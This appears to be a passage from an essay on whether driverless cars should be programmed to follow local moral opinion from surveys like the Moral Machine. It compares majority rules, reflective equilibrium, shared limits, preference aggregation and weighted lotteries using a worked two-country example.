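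A defender of local judgements can fill the gap with the argument about legitimacy, or by treating people's answers as evidence of what is right. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of judging a question correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. People who share a prejudice also don't judge independently.

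This second defence is also an argument against local variation. Suppose majorities in two countries give opposite answers to the same question in the same circumstances. If there is one right answer, one majority is wrong, and the sensible response is to pool the evidence or look for the source of the error. A local majority deserves special weight as evidence only if local people know something relevant about the place, such as how drivers and pedestrians there expect one another to behave.

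Majorities may also prefer the wrong things, such as saving executives rather than homeless people. A defender of following local judgements can reply that the Moral Machine's respondents did not stand by that preference when they set the sliders, and that a designer could discard any preference people don't endorse on reflection. But this reply would fail in a country where people did endorse the preference. Someone who would still refuse to program a car to follow it there is relying on a principle that doesn't come from local opinion.

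Age may be different from status, because old people were once young. According to the "fair innings" argument, a rule that favours the young treats people equally over their whole lives, since each person benefits from it when young and is disadvantaged by it when old. This answers part of the German objection, which compares people's risks at a single moment. But anyone who is already 75 when the rule takes effect is disadvantaged without having benefited. A person with an illness that shortens life may benefit from the rule and die before it disadvantages them.

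Following a national average can ignore the views of a minority within the nation. If 60% of a country would spare a child rather than two elderly people, a car that always spares the child gives no weight to the judgement of the other 40%. Defenders can answer that every collective decision overrides somebody. In a democracy, however, the losing side can argue its case, win a later election or go to court. People who disagree with the majority in a survey have none of these remedies unless the developer or the state provides them, and they may not know that the survey took place.

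People and products also cross borders. A tourist may be hit by a car that follows judgements she has never heard of, and a chatbot may not know which country its user is in. The usual reply is that laws already change at borders and visitors have to obey them. This is easy to accept for a rule like which side of the road to drive on, because the choice hardly matters as long as everyone follows it. The choice matters much more in a rule about who dies, but countries also differ on grave matters such as assisted dying, and few people think that visitors remain under their home country's law.

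### Disagreement is not relativism

The dilemma studies show that people in different places judge differently. Moral relativism is the much stronger claim that the truth of a moral judgement depends on a society's standards, so that sparing the child could be right in Mexico and wrong in Japan only because the two societies have different standards. Disagreement alone doesn't establish relativism, since people once disagreed about whether the Earth moves and one side was mistaken.

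The Moral Machine data are an odd basis for relativism about age, because respondents in every country tended to favour sparing the young. A relativist would also have to explain why a country's average view sets the standard, rather than the view of a city, a religion or a generation.

Relativism by itself does not require developers to respect local standards. If moral truth depends on each society's standards, so does the truth of "developers ought to respect other societies' judgements". A society that valued exporting its morals would then be right, by its own standards, to export them. Someone who thinks there is one right answer can also support local variation. They might believe that the question is too hard for any outsider to settle, or that a community has a right to make its own mistakes within limits.

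### One car in two countries

Several positions fall between copying local opinion and ignoring it. To compare them, suppose a manufacturer sells the same driverless car in country A, which has 80 million inhabitants, and country B, which has 20 million. In A, 80% of people would spare a child rather than one elderly person, and 60% would spare a child rather than two elderly people. In B, the figures are 65% and 40%.

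| Approach | Child or one elderly person | Child or two elderly people |
|---|---|---|
| Follow each country's majority | Child in both | Child in A, the pair in B |
| Follow the majority of all 100 million | Child in both | Child in both |
| Ignore age but count lives | Equal chances in both | The pair in both |
| Hold a lottery weighted by local support | Child 80% of the time in A, 65% in B | Child 60% of the time in A, 40% in B |

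*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) treats public preferences as one input to deliberation. Deliberators look for the policy that best fits public attitudes, people's behaviour and competing ethical principles. They can discard some preferences, but they should give public attitudes more weight where reasonable people disagree than where there is an ethical consensus. This approach would probably rule out programming the car to favour executives in either country. Age is harder, because sparing the child usually saves more years of life but treats the elderly person unequally. If reasonable people can disagree about this, A and B could adopt different rules, and the car's software would change at the border.

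This approach deals well with the is-ought objection, since preferences never settle a question alone. Its weakness is that the outcome depends on who deliberates. A committee that starts with equal dignity and one that starts with years of life could study the same survey and recommend opposite rules, so the choice of committee may matter more than the survey.

Another compromise is to agree on shared limits and let countries differ within them. A and B might both put people above property and forbid distinctions by gender or status. The car could then treat children differently only if the limits allowed distinctions by age. Limits like Germany's don't, so a car that counted lives would save the two elderly people in both countries, against the wishes of 60% of people in A. If the limits don't mention age, each country can set its own rule. Shared limits therefore help with this case only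 after someone has decided whether age may count, which is the question that divides the countries.

Even limits that seem neutral may reflect one country's assumptions. Under the last sentence of rule 9, people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. Awad and colleagues doubt that this can apply everywhere, because respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. People in two countries could accept the same rule but disagree about whether a jaywalker is involved in creating the risk.

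A third group of proposals looks for a fair way to combine opinions. Seth Baum argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that society has no single combined view for a machine to follow. Designers must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and these are ethical decisions in themselves. The choice between a child and two elderly people shows how much depends on them. If every inhabitant counts equally, support for sparing the child is

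0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%.

If each country counts equally, the figure is 50%. Both figures might have been far lower if the survey had offered equal treatment as a third answer.

A third answer can also leave no majority view to follow. Suppose a third of people rank the options, from best to worst, as child, pair, lottery. Another third rank them as pair, lottery, child, and the rest rank them as lottery, child, pair. Two-thirds then prefer saving the child to saving the pair, two-thirds prefer saving the pair to holding a lottery, and two-thirds prefer holding a lottery to saving the child. Whichever option the designer picks, most people would prefer one of the others.

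*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines whether Noothigattu and colleagues' method of averaging people's weights is fair to minorities. In its model, two groups disagree and everyone within a group has the same preferences. Even when everyone answers honestly, the minority gets its way in a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups' preferences move further apart.

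A simple case with two features shows the pattern. The minority is 30% of the population, both groups hold their views equally strongly, and the dilemmas are spread evenly over all possible trade-offs between the features. If the groups disagree about a third of the dilemmas, the minority wins about 28% of the disputes. If they disagree about five-sixths, it wins only about 13%. That is still better than a majority vote on each dilemma, where the minority would lose every dispute. But people can exaggerate their answers to pull the average toward their own view, and Feffer and colleagues found that whenever this settles into a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute.

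As an alternative, they discuss picking a person at random and following that person's preference, which is equivalent to the weighted lottery in the table. Each side's preference is then followed in proportion to the side's size, and no one gains by exaggerating. In country A, the two elderly people would survive 40% of the time, which respects the minority's opinion better than a fixed rule does. The lottery would probably still be illegal in Germany, because the odds would depend on the ages of the people in front of the car.
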